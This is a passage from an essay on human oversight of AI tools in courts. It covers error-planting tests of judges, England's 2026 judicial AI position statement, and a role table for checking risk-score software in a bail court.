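Planting errors among the recommendations seems the most efficient way for a court to find out whether its judges or officers catch mistakes. A test with 60 planted errors would take a few days' work and, if about half were caught, would measure the catch rate to within about 13 percentage points either way. The files also need plenty of sound recommendations, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error.

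An experiment needs a right answer to score against, and Langer and colleagues point out that some legal aims have none. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that cannot all be met at once. A court can test whether a judge notices that a conviction is false, because the old file shows whether it is, but there is no right answer to how much a defendant's youth should count.

They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. A court could prevent this by publishing its pass mark before the test. It would also have to decide how often to repeat the test, since a software update or a new set of judges could invalidate the old result.

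### England's division of the work

On 9 October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, lead judge for AI in the judiciary of England and Wales, issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. He was due to become Master of the Rolls, the country's senior civil judge, shortly afterwards. The statement complements guidance for individual judges, last updated in October 2025, on matters such as invented information and keeping private details out of public chatbots. According to Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated*, Birss reminded judges with that update that they are personally responsible for material produced in their name.

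The position statement guides senior judges in their work on AI with the Judicial Office (which supports the judiciary), the courts service (which runs the buildings and systems) and the Ministry of Justice. Its scope paragraph lists training, pilots, governance, communications and transparency, but doesn't divide them among the judges and the three bodies.

Scottish Legal News reports in *England* (2026) that a steering group chaired by the lead AI judge will oversee how courts develop, test and deploy tools. The group must assess legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can go ahead, and it provides a route for raising concerns. The Judicial College trains judges. AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.

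The individual judge has the most demanding role. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes the requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. The judge also "remains fully accountable".

This is better than most official texts on courtroom AI because a named group can refuse a tool before any judge sees it, and a judge who notices something odd has somewhere to report it. By contrast, Canadian Lawyer carried a complaint that Quebec's guidelines list prohibitions without guidance on how judges should use the technology properly.

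The duty to verify every output is the weak part. Suppose software builds a chronology with 200 entries, and a judge needs a minute to check each one against the documents. Checking them all would take more than three hours and still would not reveal an event the software left out. Most judges would probably check a sample. If ten of the 200 entries were wrong and the judge checked 20 at random, the chance of finding no errors would be about one in three. The judiciary's pilots examined how much human checking different uses need, so the steering group should be able to set an amount for each tool. A judge who did that much checking would have met a known standard, and the group would be responsible if it had set the amount too low.

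"Fully accountable" is also too broad. An English judge should answer for the ruling, but the people who approved a bad tool should answer for the tool. Otherwise the statement is open to Green's objection that oversight rules shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who have to use it.

The ministry's position needs the most clarification. In December 2025 it told Parliament, in answer to a question about AI in the courts, that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies (Ministry of Justice, *Courts*, 2025). By June 2026 it was planning to give Crown Court judges AI assistants that would analyse case material, research the law and identify cases ready for trial, according to another Scottish Legal News article headed *England*. In September the minister Sarah Sackman said that the government could not leave the courts "stuck in the analogue age" while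 City law firms moved ahead (Rose, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*, 2026).

The ministry promotes the tools while helping to govern them, although its wish for faster courts is legitimate. A judge's duty to approve outputs covers only the outputs that the judge uses. If software wrongly left a case off the list of those ready for trial, judges might not see the mistake, and a defendant could wait in custody for months. Someone would have to sample the omitted cases to find such mistakes.

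What courts measure will also affect which roles they take seriously. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, describes a review that found the justice system measures how efficient AI is but not whether it helps people with their legal problems. The judiciary's pilots did, however, test whether the tools were reliable.

### A role table for the bail court

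A court does not have to wait for a new law or a new body before finding out who does what. It can list each purpose that someone in the process is supposed to serve, name the holder, and write down the holder's powers, information, time, standard and record. For the court in the bail example, the table might look like this:

| Purpose | Holder | Power | Information | Time | Standard | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
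| Enter the man's history | Pretrial officer | Can change an answer | The database entry | Forty forms in a morning | Finish before the hearings | The completed form |
| Compare the answers with the old court files | Nobody | – | – | – | – | – |
| Choose how much risk justifies jail | Court administration, for every case | Can change the software's threshold | Totals from past cases | No deadline | None written | A software setting |
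| Choose how much risk justifies jail | Judge, for this case | Can reject the recommendation | This man's report and hearing | A few minutes | The bail law | The order |
| Dispute false facts | Defence lawyer | Can object, but cannot change the form | The client's memory, and the report if the court shares it | A few minutes | Duty to the client | The transcript |
| Watch the tool across cases | Court administration, by assumption | Can suspend the tool | Monthly totals | No hours set aside | None written | Monthly figures |

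Nobody compares the answers with the old files. A court can't assign this check to the defence lawyer, who works for one side and has no reason to point out a missing conviction, only one listed by mistake. In San Francisco, the missing jail term lowered the score, and no defence lawyer would have volunteered it.

The court could give this role to a second officer, who would open the old file whenever the tool recommends detention and the form lists a violent conviction. The officer would need the power to change the answer on the form and recalculate the score. The officer would check that the old file confirms the conviction and keep a copy of the page showing how the case ended as the record. If the file were unavailable before the hearing, the report would describe the conviction as unconfirmed. To catch mistakes like San Francisco's, the officer would also have to check a sample of low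 scores.

Both the administration and the judge decide how much risk justifies jail. The administration decided for everyone when it chose the score at which the software recommends detention, and the judge decides again for each defendant. If a defendant should not have been jailed, each can blame the other. The administration can say that the judge was free to reject the recommendation, and the judge can say that the court's own software recommended detention.

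One option is to show the judge the score without a recommendation, so that the judge alone sets the threshold. Decisions would be less consistent, since judges would draw the line in different places. Another option is for a legislature to set the threshold publicly, as Kentucky's did, and leave the judge to decide whether the defendant is an exception. Where no legislature has acted, dropping the recommendation seems better. Kentucky's experience suggests that a recommendation changes decisions even when the judge already knows the level of risk, and a court administration has no obvious mandate to change who goes to jail.

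### Costs and overlaps

If the second officer checks four convictions per session, at ten minutes each, that is 1,000 checks and about 167 hours over 250 sessions a year. If one entry in 50 is false, the officer will find 20 a year. Each takes roughly eight hours of checking to find, which is far less than three weeks in jail. If only one in 1,000 is false, the same work will find one, and the money might do more good elsewhere. Before deciding, the court could check a few hundred old forms to estimate how often entries are false.

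The table could also become another way to reassure people. An administration could write a name in every row, publish the result and change nothing, and Green's criticism of human oversight would then apply to the table. The record column offers some protection if it requires evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work. A page copied from the old file is better evidence than a signature, although an officer can copy a page without reading it. Keeping records also takes time, so a court that requires one for every role will have less time for hearings.

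Judicial independence limits who may define the judge's role. A court administration can give the judge more time and better information, but the standard the judge must meet has to come from the law and the appeal courts.

Some overlap will remain however carefully the court fills in the table. When the man says that no court ever convicted him, the judge has to decide the case, consider a possible error and give him a proper hearing within the same few minutes. Several of the nine purposes might favour adjourning to look for the old file, but he could spend another night in jail while someone finds it. The judge cannot use the table to decide which matters more. The court could make the choice less painful by keeping the second officer on call during hearings, with access to the old files.
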